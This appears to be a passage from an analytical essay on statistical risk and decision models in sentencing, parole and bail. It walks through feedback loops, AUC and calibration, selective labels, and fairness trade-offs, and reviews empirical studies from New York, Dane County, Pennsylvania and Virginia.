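The argument is weaker in sentencing than in the example because Condorcet's theorem also requires a shared goal, which the federal judges interviewed by Clancy and colleagues often lacked. Even where the theorem's conditions hold, sound versions of it show only that larger groups become more reliable, not infallible, according to *Jury theorems*. List and Pettit add that a judge is less tempted to copy if she suspects that others are copying too. But she may not be able to tell, because a copied sentence looks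 the same in the data as an independent one.

When judges copy the usual sentence instead of weighing the case themselves, the usual sentence becomes weaker evidence of what the right sentence is, but the argument from equal treatment is no weaker. If the aim is for similar offenders to receive similar sentences, judges who copy the average achieve it.

Copying also does less harm if judges state their own views first. In one of List and Pettit's examples, everyone honestly reveals a private judgement and then votes with the majority. The final vote is unanimous and just as reliable as the original majority, although it no longer shows how close the split was. A court could ask each judge to enter a provisional sentence before she sees the prediction, and train the model only on provisional sentences. She might not try very hard, though, if she knows the prediction will follow. Poama examined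 three institutional remedies for free-riding and concluded that none was both feasible and desirable.

### A model trained on its own advice

Judges can gradually lose their independence without copying the prediction outright. Suppose the three judges who would give 8, 16 and 24 months for the same burglary use a model that the court retrains each year to predict the average of the previous year's sentences. Each year, after the retraining, each judge moves halfway from her last sentence towards the prediction.

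| Year | Lenient judge | Middle judge | Severe judge | Next prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advice | 8 | 16 | 24 | 16 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 3 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 16 |

In three years, the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges' sentences falls from sixteen months to two. A newly appointed judge would see sentences of 15 to 17 months and could reasonably take them for a settled consensus. But the average is still what the court happened to give in the year before it started using the model.

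The gap keeps shrinking only because each judge starts from her last sentence, which the advice has already influenced. If the judges returned each year to their original views of 8, 16 and 24 months and then moved halfway to the prediction, they would give 12, 16 and 20 every year, so the gap would halve once and then stay the same. The long-term effect depends on how far real judges move towards the advice, which is an empirical question, and just as much on whether the advice changes what they would have chosen without it.

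If every judge followed every prediction, courts would keep deciding cases as they had in the past. Bex and Prakken point out that the model's measured accuracy would then rise to 100%, and lawyers would tend to treat the predicted decision as legally correct even if nobody could justify it.

Supporters can reply that a decision model, unlike a printed table, changes with the judges. Under Chiao's proposal, each new sentence becomes training data, so the prediction should follow if judges become more lenient. Suppose all three judges come to believe that ten months is right for this burglary, and each sentences halfway between that view and the prediction. The average sentence falls from 16 months to 13, then 11.5, then 10.75. If *w* is the weight they give the prediction, then after *n* years

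remaining gap = *w*ⁿ × original gap.

If judges give the prediction a weight of one half, the average sentence falls to 10.75 months after three years, which closes most of the six-month gap. With a weight of nine-tenths, the average is still about 13.5 months after five years, and with full weight it stays at 16. The average also falls more slowly if the court trains the model on the last five years of sentences instead of one. With a weight of one half, it is then about 12.4 months after three years.

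The reply therefore works only while judges give real weight to views they formed without the model. It fails if they defer to the model completely. It also fails if new judges learn from the model what a burglary deserves, because there are then no independent judicial opinions for the model to reflect.

Retraining also barely changes the prediction when one judge notices a mistake before her colleagues do. Suppose one judge in a court of twenty decides that ten months is right, while the others continue to give sixteen. If she moves halfway to the prediction of sixteen, she gives thirteen months, and the court's average falls by less than five days. Next year, she and her colleagues will still see a prediction close to sixteen months, but her colleagues won't see the reasons that might have persuaded them to change their minds.

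## Can a model forecast reoffending better than a judge or parole board?

Researchers can sometimes use a risk model to show that judges are making poor forecasts, because they can check the model's forecasts against what people did after release. A decision model cannot show that a whole court is mistaken, because it lacks this check.

### From a record to a label

Suppose a simple risk model knows two facts about Cole. It starts every offender at −1.5, adds 0.6 because he is under thirty, and adds another 0.5 because he has a recent conviction. His total, *s*, is −0.4. A standard formula turns the total into a probability:

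p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) = 1 / (1 + e^0.4) ≈ 40%.

This method is called logistic regression. The numbers here are invented, but in a real tool the analyst chooses the weights that best fit the records of people already released. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the evidence is mixed on whether machine learning forecasts crime better than a weighted sum like this one. This may be because a criminal record consists of a short list of facts, such as age and past arrests, with few patterns that would require a complicated method to detect.

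A judge or board often sees a label such as "high risk" instead of the probability, so someone has to choose a cut-off. Suppose releasing a person who will reoffend does harm *H*, and holding a person who would not have reoffended does harm *W*. Holding someone with risk *p* then does less expected harm than releasing him if

p × H > (1 − p) × W, or p > W / (W + H).

Cole's risk of reoffending is 40%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50% and he goes free, but if missing a reoffender is four times as bad as imprisoning someone needlessly, the cut-off drops to 20% and he stays in prison. Nobody can work out from reoffending data how many needless years in prison are as bad as one robbery, and the answer may differ for a shoplifter and a rapist. A developer who sets the cut-off has therefore made a value judgement on the judge's behalf, even if it looks like a technical setting.

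### What an AUC of 0.64 means for 100 prisoners

Counting correct labels is a poor way to grade a model. If only 5% of people reoffend, a program that labels everyone "safe" is right 95% of the time. Researchers therefore usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't depend on where the cut-off for "safe" is set.

*The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 studies of eleven common tools. It gave most weight to the sixteen studies that had more than 500 participants and no author who had helped develop the tool. The AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. The LSI-R, which Pennsylvania's parole staff would use on Cole, had a combined AUC of 0.64. The highest combined AUC was 0.73, for a tool used on people under federal supervision.

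In a group of 100 prisoners, 40 of whom will be arrested again within three years of release, there are 40 × 60 = 2,400 ways to pair someone who will be arrested with someone who won't. The AUC is the share of those pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the person who will be arrested. The table also has columns showing what happens if a board labels the 40 highest scorers "high risk". These columns assume that the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread.

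| AUC | Pairs in the right order | "High risk" and later arrested | "High risk" and not arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 1,200 | 16 | 24 |
| 0.57 | 1,368 | 18 | 22 |
| 0.64 | 1,536 | 21 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 1,800 | 25 | 15 |
| 1.00 (perfect) | 2,400 | 40 | 0 |

At 0.64, the high-risk label is right for about half the people who get it, and 19 of the 40 future arrests are of people the board labelled safer. Even at 0.75, the top of the range in the main studies, the board would wrongly label about 30 people, 15 as high risk and 15 as safer.

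The AUC also doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual reoffending rates. Doubling every risk estimate would leave the ranking and the AUC unchanged, but a judge who read "60%" for a true 30% might send many more people to prison. Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for Static-99, a tool for sexual offenders. In the larger study, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. Fazel and colleagues judged fourteen of the sixteen main studies to be at high risk of bias. They also found that only its developers had tested OASys, the tool used in England and Wales.

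A model with these figures may still be useful, because the judge's forecasts may be less accurate. To find out, researchers need to measure the judge's forecasts too.

### Why judges are hard to grade

Judges seldom write down the probability that someone will reoffend, so researchers usually have only the judges' decisions. A decision is a poor guide to the judge's forecast for two reasons.

The first problem is selective labels, which arises because reoffending can be observed only among prisoners who are released. Suppose 100 prisoners look identical on paper and the board frees twenty of them, five of whom are later arrested. A model trained on those twenty gives all 100 a risk of 25%. But the board also met the prisoners, and if it held the ones who talked about revenge, the true risk among the remaining eighty might be 45%. The model's estimate would then make it look, wrongly, as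 if those eighty were no more dangerous than the twenty who were freed.

The second is that judges have aims other than preventing reoffending, which economists call the *omitted payoff* problem. A board that refuses parole to an elderly murderer may know that he is harmless but think he deserves more time. That refusal should not count as a bad forecast, because the board did not base it on a prediction that he would reoffend.

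Laboratory experiments avoid both problems by asking people for a forecast about offenders whose later records are known. In a well-known example by Dressel and Farid (2018), people with no legal training did about as well as COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the design helped these participants, because they learned after each answer whether they had been right, which no judge does. People did considerably worse in later experiments without that feedback. Participants in all these experiments also read a few relevant facts that had been neatly set out for them, while a judge has to pick the relevant ones out of police reports and speeches. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how well judges forecast reoffending.

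Studies of real decisions have to deal with both problems statistically, and some do very little. A simulation for Virginia's sentencing tool, for example, assigned prisoners the reoffending rate of released people with the same score, which assumes that judges had noticed nothing else relevant to the prisoners' risk. The two New York studies below do much more.

### Whom New York's parole board released

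New York amended its parole law in 2011 to make the board centre its decisions on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending. *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022) examines how closely the board's decisions followed risk. At the time, the board was granting parole in about 20% of cases.

In one study, researchers trained a model on 4,168 men released on parole between 2012 and 2015, using 91 facts about each, including age, sentence and past arrests. It predicted whether a man would be arrested for any offense, or for a violent felony, within three years. It combined several kinds of model, including a random forest, and gave more weight to those that predicted well on data held back from training. The AUC was 0.79 for any arrest and about 0.72 for violent felony arrests, and the predicted probabilities were well calibrated.

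The model predicted much the same range of risk for the men the board released as for those it refused. About 31% of the released men were arrested again within three years. The model predicts that the figure would have been 35% if the board had released everyone.

That last prediction depends on how accurate the model's forecasts are for men the board refused, so Laqueur and Copus checked those forecasts in several ways. One check used 3,642 men who were refused and then had another hearing. If the board had seen something damning that was missing from the data, these men should have done worse at the second hearing than a model of the board's decisions predicted. They did slightly better, as their average predicted chance of parole was 20% and 24% got it. This is weak evidence, because the hearings were usually two years apart and the men may have changed.

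A better check used 6,784 men whom the board had denied parole and who were released later, when their sentences ended. Their arrests were on record, so the selective labels problem largely disappears for them. The typical gap between the last hearing and release was only about nine months, too short for most of the men to have become much safer. The model predicted their overall arrest rate well, but it predicted that 9% would be arrested for a violent felony, and 11.7% were. The board may therefore have noticed some danger that was not recorded in the data.

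The researchers also used a change at the board to check the model's predictions. After hostile press coverage and the appointment of new commissioners, the release rate rose to 31% in 2017, so the board probably released some men it would have refused earlier. If these additional men, about a third of those released that year, account for the whole gap between the predicted arrest rate of 15% within a year and the actual rate of 17.6%, their risk was around 50% higher than predicted. The rate of violent arrests matched the prediction.

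The worst of these errors was about 50%, so Laqueur and Copus also calculated results on the assumption that every refused man was twice as risky as the model estimated. They found that, even on this cautious assumption, the board could have released 49% of the men instead of 20% without raising the arrest rate. If the model's estimates were right, it could have released 80%. Or it could have kept releasing 20% and chosen safer men, which would have cut the three-year arrest rate from 33% to 17% on the cautious assumption, or to 10% if the model's estimates were right.

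In the first result, the rearrest rate stays the same when more people are released, but the number of people arrested rises. If the board releases 20 of 100 men and 33% are rearrested, about seven men have new arrests. If it releases 49 at the same rate, about sixteen do. Some of the extra nine would have been arrested anyway after finishing their sentences. Still, a governor who doubled releases because of this study should expect more arrests of parolees.

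The cautious assumption doubles every refused man's risk but keeps the men in the same order. If the board knew things that would change that order, the model's choices would be worse than the calculation suggests. Among the men who served their full terms, the AUC was 0.72 for any arrest, so the order was mostly accurate for them. But the same check is impossible for men serving life, because their sentences never end.

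Laqueur and Copus say they cannot tell from these results whether the board misjudged risk or cared more about something else, such as retribution or the headlines if a freed murderer killed again. Their data give some support to the second explanation. About 1% of the men released after second-degree murder were arrested for a violent offence, compared with almost 12% of those released after third-degree burglary. That gap would make sense if the board held murderers to a much stricter standard. But murderers may also be safer as a group by the time they are eligible for parole, so the gap alone doesn't prove that it did.

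I conclude that the model was much better than the board at picking men who would avoid arrest, but the board may not have been trying very hard to pick them.

### Bail judges in New York City

Bail decisions test forecasting more cleanly, because judges deciding whether to hold someone before trial have fewer legitimate aims. In New York City, the law allowed them to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, uses the city's bail records. In that paper, "crime" mostly means failing to appear in court.

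They dealt with selective labels by using the fact that chance largely decides which judge hears a case. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 14 fail to appear, and a strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 fail to appear. Because of the chance assignment, the two judges' defendants are alike on average. A researcher can have the model choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 released defendants to hold. The lenient judge released all ten, so their outcomes are known. If six of them failed to appear, the model has matched the strict judge's release rate with eight failures instead of twelve.

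The method can't test predictions for the ten people whom even the lenient judge held, so Kleinberg and colleagues tried a range of assumptions about what those people would have done if released. Laqueur and Copus point out that the method would work poorly for parole, because if the most lenient commissioner releases 40% of prisoners, predictions for the other 60% can't be tested.

In the simulations, the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. Strict judges drew the extra people they jailed from across the whole range of risk, rather than choosing the most dangerous of those whom lenient judges released. Judges also seemed to give too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people charged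 with minor offenses and jail low-risk people charged with serious ones.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' own decisions, and following that model would have reduced crime more than the judges did. Dawes found the same effect with his admissions committee, but here it appeared in a court and could be checked against an outcome. On balance, whatever the model left out, including anything the judges noticed in the courtroom, seems to have made their decisions worse. In Houston, Manchanda and colleagues traced puzzling bail decisions to details missing from the data, but that doesn't show that the details improved the decisions.

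### Could any aim explain the judges' choices?

Even at a bail hearing, a judge may have aims that the model leaves out, such as going easier on teenagers. The economist Ashesh Rambachan developed a test that allows for such aims. It checks whether any consistent set of preferences, within limits, could explain a judge's decisions if her forecasts were accurate.

If a judge forecasts accurately and applies the same standard to all young defendants, whatever that standard is, those she releases should not be riskier than those she holds. Checking this requires knowing how risky the held defendants were, and random assignment of cases to judges gives an upper limit. Suppose a lenient judge releases 95 of 100 young defendants with good records, and eight fail to appear. At most, the other five would also have failed, for a total of 13. The first judge releases 70 of 100 similar defendants, and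 five fail to appear, so at most eight of the 30 she held, or 27%, would have failed. If she also releases young defendants with bad records, 45% of whom fail to appear, she cannot be both forecasting accurately and applying a single standard.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test for systematic prediction mistakes to the 25 judges with the most cases between 2008 and 2013, who together decided 243,118 cases. Twelve of the 25 failed when the test allowed judges to apply different standards by race and age. Five still failed after a correction for the false alarms that come from testing many judges at once, so the result is usually summarized as at least 20% of the judges making systematic mistakes. Passing the test doesn't prove that the other judges forecast well.

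The clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the lowest or highest fifth of predicted risk. Judges treated these defendants as more alike than they were. In the middle of the range, every judge's decisions were consistent with accurate forecasts.

A judge could still fail the test for a good reason. If she cares about something the data leave out, such as a defendant's family, and it is related to his risk, her decisions may look like forecasting errors. Rambachan and Ludwig acknowledge this and describe the result as a joint test of the judges' forecasts and the paper's assumptions about what judges want.

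The reanalysis also supports a more cautious conclusion about replacing judges with a model. Under most views of how bad a needless detention is, a statistical rule did better than the judges who failed the test, but over a middle range of views it did no better or did worse. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi interpret the results as favouring the rule where judges make systematic mistakes, but as ambiguous where it replaces all their decisions. The model behind the rule had an AUC of only about 0.69, so even a fairly weak model can improve on some judges in some cases. The AUC alone therefore can't show whether a model forecasts reoffending better than a judge or parole board.

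Other bail studies suggest that the answer depends on the judge and the tool. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did at least as well. In a randomised bail trial, the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor checklist, were less accurate than the decisions of judges working without it.

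### One score, two groups

A model that forecasts better than judges on average may still make different mistakes about different groups. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the risk-assessment tool COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The tool's maker and several researchers replied that the comparison was misleading because the two groups had different rearrest rates.

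Suppose a model rates everyone's risk of reoffending as either 60% ("high") or 20% ("low"), and both figures match the actual reoffending rates in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high | 75 | 25 |
| … later arrested | 45 | 15 |
| … not arrested | 30 | 10 |
| Labelled low | 25 | 75 |
| … later arrested | 5 | 15 |
| … not arrested | 20 | 60 |
| Rearrest rate | 50% | 30% |
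| False-positive rate | 30 / 50 = 60% | 10 / 70 ≈ 14% |
| False-negative rate | 5 / 50 = 10% | 15 / 30 = 50% |

The false-positive rate is the share of people without a new arrest whom the model had labelled high risk. It is 60% in group A, more than four times the rate in group B. Yet a judge can take "high" to mean a 60% chance of a new arrest for anyone in either group.

No adjustment can remove the conflict while the rearrest rates differ, short of perfect prediction. Write *b* for a group's rearrest rate, *v* for the share of "high" labels that prove right, and *m* for the false-negative rate. Counting the people in the table gives

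false-positive rate = b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m).

If *v* and *m* are the same in both groups but *b* is not, the false-positive rates have to differ.

A court could make the two groups' false positive rates match. To bring group A's rate down to 14%, it could relabel 57 of the 75 "high" people as "low", chosen at random. But people with the same 60% risk would then get different labels depending on their group, and "low" would mean a risk of about 48% in group A and 20% in group B. The change would benefit people in group A who would not have reoffended, but judges could no longer rely on the label to mean the same thing for everyone, and anyone wrongly released may harm new victims.

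Although these features of a model conflict, existing decisions may be so far from the best available that a court can improve on several of them at once. Laqueur and Copus calculated that New York's board could have removed the racial gap in release rates and still achieved almost all of the increase in releases. Kleinberg and colleagues also found that their gains were compatible with smaller racial disparities. Equal release rates are a different goal from equal false-positive rates, so the arithmetic above still applies to both results.

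### An arrest is not a crime

This section has so far counted a new arrest as reoffending, but people commit crimes that nobody reports, and the police arrest some people who have done nothing. If the police watch one group more closely, its members will have more arrests for the same behaviour, both in the records a model learns from and in the records researchers use to test it. Good calibration then shows only that the model predicts arrests well.

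Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) build on this in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* to challenge the usual view that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. They agree that a fairness constraint can make a model worse at predicting rearrest. But they argue that if rearrest is a biased measure of crime, some of that lost accuracy comes from no longer predicting the bias, and the model may get no worse at predicting crime.

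One paper used the COMPAS data that ProPublica published to compare Black defendants with others who had similar records, reweighting or matching people so that the groups resembled each other. Black defendants' risk scores were 12% to 19% higher, depending on the method. The paper also reports that common statistical models trained on these data widened the gap. It presents these effects as causal, but that depends on the data including every relevant difference between the groups, which is hard to establish.

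Whether making a model fairer makes it worse at forecasting reoffending depends on the true reoffending rates, which arrest records can't show. Suppose 100 people return from prison to each of two neighbourhoods, North and South, and 40 in each commit another crime. The police catch half the offenders in North and a quarter in South, so there are 20 arrests in North and 10 in South. A model trained on these arrests rates people in North as twice as risky as people in South. Forcing it to give both neighbourhoods the same average score would make it worse at predicting arrests but better at comparing the true risks.

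Now suppose that 40 people reoffend in North and 20 in South, and the police catch half in both, so there are again 20 arrests in North and 10 in South. This time the same constraint hides a real difference, and the loss it causes is also real. Nobody could tell from the arrests alone which of the two situations was the true one.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist. This supports their case against treating rearrest as a true measure of reoffending, but it also makes it hard to show that a particular fairness constraint brings a model's predictions closer to actual reoffending. Their argument therefore gives more reason to doubt the measured loss of accuracy from fairness constraints than to conclude that there is no loss.

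Laqueur and Copus cite research comparing arrests with surveys of crime victims, which suggests that racial gaps in arrests for violence mostly reflect differences in offending, not in detection. They accept that policing of drug possession differs by race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say they know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. Victim surveys can help with this disagreement because they don't depend on whom the police arrest, but they can only cover crimes whose victim survived and saw the offender.

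Choosing a narrower outcome reduces the problem. A model that predicts violent felonies depends less on police discretion than one that predicts any arrest, though there are fewer cases to train it on. Failure to appear is better still because the court records it directly, which is another reason to trust the bail studies more than the parole study. But a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will hurt someone, which is much harder to measure than whether he will miss a hearing.

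## What do judges and parole boards do with the advice?

A judge can agree with a machine's advice without having followed it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges deciding bail made the choice a risk tool recommended in 75.5% of cases when they saw the recommendation and in 69.9% when they did not. Only the difference, 5.6 percentage points, can be attributed to the advice.

To measure that difference, researchers need two similar sets of cases, one decided with the advice and one without it. Dane County created such sets deliberately. In Pennsylvania, they arose by accident because some forecasts reached the parole board late. In Virginia, they arose because the state introduced a risk score for some offenders and not others.

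### A bail score in every second case

The Dane County trial began in mid-2017. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) believe it was the first randomised trial of how a risk score affects judges' decisions in real criminal cases. A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The judge got a printout from the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor bail checklist, only if the number was even. Prosecutors could not see which number was coming next, so they could not steer a case into either group.

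The printout gave scores from 1 to 6 for the risks of a missed court date and a new crime, and flagged a risk of violence. It also recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which is release on a signed promise to return. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Sometimes a lawyer added something about the person's job or family.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial and reported how often judges required cash bail.

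| What the tool recommended | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Judges required cash less often when the tool recommended release and more often when it recommended cash. These shifts cancelled out, so the bottom row shows little overall change. For people with bad scores, the printout raised the chance of a cash requirement by about eight percentage points. The advice removed about one in five disagreements between judges and the tool, raising agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. Either shift alone could be partly due to chance, but the overall rise in agreement is unlikely to be.

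It is harder to tell whether the changed decisions were better. Nobody knows what the people who had to post cash would have done on a signature bond, which is the selective labels problem again. Randomisation solves part of this problem. In Imai and colleagues' counts, 503 people in the printout group got a signature bond and committed no new crime, compared with 494 in the other group. Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond. Nine more of them got one in the printout group, so about nine fewer had to post cash needlessly. The printout group also had nine fewer people who got a signature bond and then committed a crime (202 against 211). That makes about eighteen fewer mistakes in some 945 cases, which could easily be due to chance. The same count for missed court dates slightly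 favours the group without the printout.

Ben-Michael and colleagues, using a slightly updated version of the data, found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but on the raw counts for new crimes, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. The advice raised agreement by less than six points, so the trial might have missed the improvement even if every extra agreement had corrected a mistake. The trial is good evidence that the advice changed few decisions, but much weaker evidence about whether those changes were improvements.

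The results are also interim, covering the first twelve months of a thirty-month trial in one county. A judge who reads printouts in half her cases may learn what they tend to recommend and apply it in the other half, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. The researchers used only each person's first case, partly to reduce this problem. They also found hints that the printout made judges more lenient with women at every level of risk and stricter with men it rated risky, but the data include only 400 women.

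The tool on its own would have been harsher than the judges. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges working without it required cash in 25%, and it would have imposed cash on more people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model the researchers tested also did worse than the judges. The tool's cut-off may be partly to blame, because its recommendations combine a forecast with a local policy on how much risk to tolerate. A judge who overrode a recommendation may have accepted the forecast but rejected the policy.

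### Forecasts that missed the hearing

In the second half of 2012, Pennsylvania's parole board was starting to use the random-forest forecasts. Staff prepared one for almost every prisoner, but some were not ready by the interview. Berk treated these delays as close to a random trial. Among 14,283 prisoners who had just become eligible for parole, the board released 62% of those it considered without a forecast and 58% of those with one.

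The two groups were similar on most measures, but staff had given priority to people serving time for violent crimes, who made up 54% of all prisoners with a timely forecast and 34% of those without. The board granted parole to 52% of violent offenders and 62% of the rest. If the imbalance was the same among newly eligible prisoners, it alone would produce a gap of about two percentage points in the parole rate (20% × 10 points), half of the observed drop.

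Berk therefore looked at violent and non-violent offenders separately. When the algorithm predicted no arrest, seeing the forecast changed the parole rate by at most five percentage points. Some predictions of a violent arrest were associated with bigger changes. Among non-violent offenders with a highly reliable prediction of violence, the board paroled 54% when it did not see the prediction and 39% when it did. Among violent offenders, the same kind of prediction made almost no difference (40% without it, 41% with it), yet seeing a prediction of medium reliability was associated with a fall from 61% to 43%. These results are too inconsistent to support a simple explanation, and Berk does not report how many prisoners were in each group. He concluded that the board still made decisions largely as it had before. Its members already had a risk checklist and each prisoner's record, so the forecast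 often gave them no new information.

Berk also argued that the forecasts had changed which prisoners got parole. He trained a model on decisions the board had made with forecasts and applied it to 5,153 prisoners whose forecasts came late. The model predicted refusal for 17% of those the board had paroled, and parole for 48% of those it had refused. He warned against taking these figures literally, but inferred that a substantial number of decisions might well have been different.

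The figures don't support even that inference. The projected reversals total about 29% of cases, but Berk's models of the board's decisions were right only about 70% of the time. Such a model would therefore mispredict about 30% of decisions even if the forecasts had changed nothing.

The last part of the study compares 10,381 people paroled before and after the forecasts became routine, each followed for two years. The odds of an arrest for a non-violent crime while under supervision were 19% lower afterwards, and the odds of an arrest for a violent crime were 34% lower. The share of parolees arrested for any crime fell from roughly 35% to 30%, and the share arrested for a violent crime fell from about 3.3% to 2.3%.

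Those are large improvements for a board that had barely changed its habits. To lower the rate by five points through better choices, it would have had to replace about one parolee in eight, releasing people with a 20% risk instead of people with a 60% risk. Berk himself raises the worry that the result is too good to be true, but answers that the arrest data cover a much longer period than the decision data, so the board may have used the forecasts more later on. He knew of no other reform at the time, but acknowledges that prison and parole supervision practices were often changing. The forecasts were also introduced gradually over six months, which makes it harder to separate their effect from an ordinary trend. The fall in arrests may be real, but the evidence that the forecasts caused it is weak.

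### A ticked box in Virginia

Virginia offers the best evidence on sentencing itself. In 1994 the state abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it set a goal of keeping a quarter of non-violent offenders out of jail and prison, and planned to use a risk score to select them. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened after the score came into use statewide in July 2002.

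The score covered people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud who had no record of violence and for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison. A prosecutor or probation officer added up points on a worksheet for factors such as age, sex, employment and past incarceration. The judge received a cover sheet that showed the guideline range and, just below it, a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". A tick meant that the offender had scored below the cut-off. The score itself appeared on a later page, as a number of points rather than a percentage.

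Stevenson and Doleac isolated the effect of the recommendation by comparing people just below the cut-off, who received it, with people just above, who did not but were otherwise much alike. Those just above were six percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Yet judges followed the recommendation in only 44% of the cases that had one.

The judges' response to the tick described here is partly the prosecutors' response. About nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia came from guilty pleas, many of them with a sentence agreed in advance, and the prosecutor could see the risk score while bargaining.

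Stevenson and Doleac measured the overall effect by comparing changes among offenders who were eligible for the score with changes among those who were not. Although the state had designed a tool that could only recommend leniency, incarceration did not fall. The *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published study estimates an increase of about one percentage point, well within the range of chance.

Judges probably also treated an empty box as a reason for a longer sentence. If ticked offenders got shorter sentences and the average stayed the same, offenders without a tick must have got longer ones. The estimates fit this account. Sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of offenders with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest, changes that the state's average did not reveal.

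Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only make the sentencing guidelines harsher, since a high score raised the top of the recommended range by 50%, 100% or 300%. Yet after the state introduced it, people convicted of rape were five percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 24% shorter. Several judges had told the researchers that if someone they treated leniently offended again, they could point to a low score as a second opinion. This may explain the more lenient sentences, although the researchers did not test it directly and sex offenders made up only 3% of the cases.

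### Why reoffending did not fall

Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk offenders reduced crime, though it ought to do so even if the total stays the same. In the appendix, they estimate that new felony convictions within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points, a change that could be due to chance.

Part of the reason is that imprisoning risky offenders in place of safe ones would prevent few reconvictions. Among offenders who stayed in the community, the riskiest tenth had a reconviction rate about 14 percentage points higher than the safest tenth. If the score led judges to imprison five more risky offenders and five fewer safe ones in every hundred cases, that would avoid 0.7 reconvictions (5 × 0.14), even if prison prevented every reconviction. The study's margin of error is about one point, so it could not have detected a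 benefit that small. The Virginia data do rule out a benefit on the scale of the bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which crime fell by up to a quarter. A benefit that large would have cut reconvictions by almost five points.

The score was also a weak predictor. Its AUC was 0.579, and a random forest that Stevenson and Doleac built with many more variables reached only 0.591. They suggest this is because the offenders were so similar. Ranking a teenage drug dealer as a higher risk than a seventy-year-old leaving prison after four decades is easy and raises a tool's AUC, but Virginia's score had few such pairs to rank.

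The researchers put most weight on another explanation, that judges had aims the score did not reflect. Being under thirty added 13 points to an offender's score, while five or more earlier incarcerations added nine. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Although judges used the advice, they were six or seven percentage points more likely to spare people under 23 than older people with the same score and guideline recommendation.

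This is an example of the omitted payoff problem, and it bears on the claim that judges forecast badly. A judge who releases a nineteen-year-old with a high score may know the risk and still think the defendant deserves another chance. Stevenson and Doleac conclude that earlier research may have overstated both judges' errors and the gains from correcting them. They suspect that the same reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions, where prevention is supposed to be the only aim.

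Introducing the score still raised young offenders' chance of jail or prison by four percentage points relative to older offenders. If judges had followed its advice fully, the increase would have been about fifteen points.

The simulation's other results depend on what counts as following the advice. Some low-risk offenders faced prison under the guidelines, and for them "alternative punishment" could mean either probation or a shorter stay in the local jail. The incarceration rate would have fallen by about 19 percentage points if every low-risk offender had avoided custody, but by only about seven if those facing prison had spent a year in jail instead. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe strict adherence as a trade-off, with less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young.

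### Mercy, unevenly given

Judges' exceptions favoured some vulnerable groups but not others. In Virginia, Black offenders received sentences about 12% longer than other offenders with the same score, the same guideline recommendation and the same judge. Women and unemployed people received shorter sentences. These findings do not prove that race caused the difference, because the worksheets leave out much of what a judge hears. Still, people could not expect the same treatment just because the advice in their cases was the same.

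Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the score widened the racial gap statewide, but they could not rule out a moderate increase. Among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the tick, sentences for Black offenders rose by about 17% relative to those for white offenders. Black offenders had higher scores on average, and these judges were also more willing to disregard a high score when the offender was white.

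Another study of Virginia, led by Yi-Jen Ho, covers more than 50,000 convictions and reaches a more favorable conclusion about the score. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, a recommendation made low-risk offenders 16% more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for theft. These figures describe only people who got the recommendation, so there may have been no change overall if people who did not get it fared worse.

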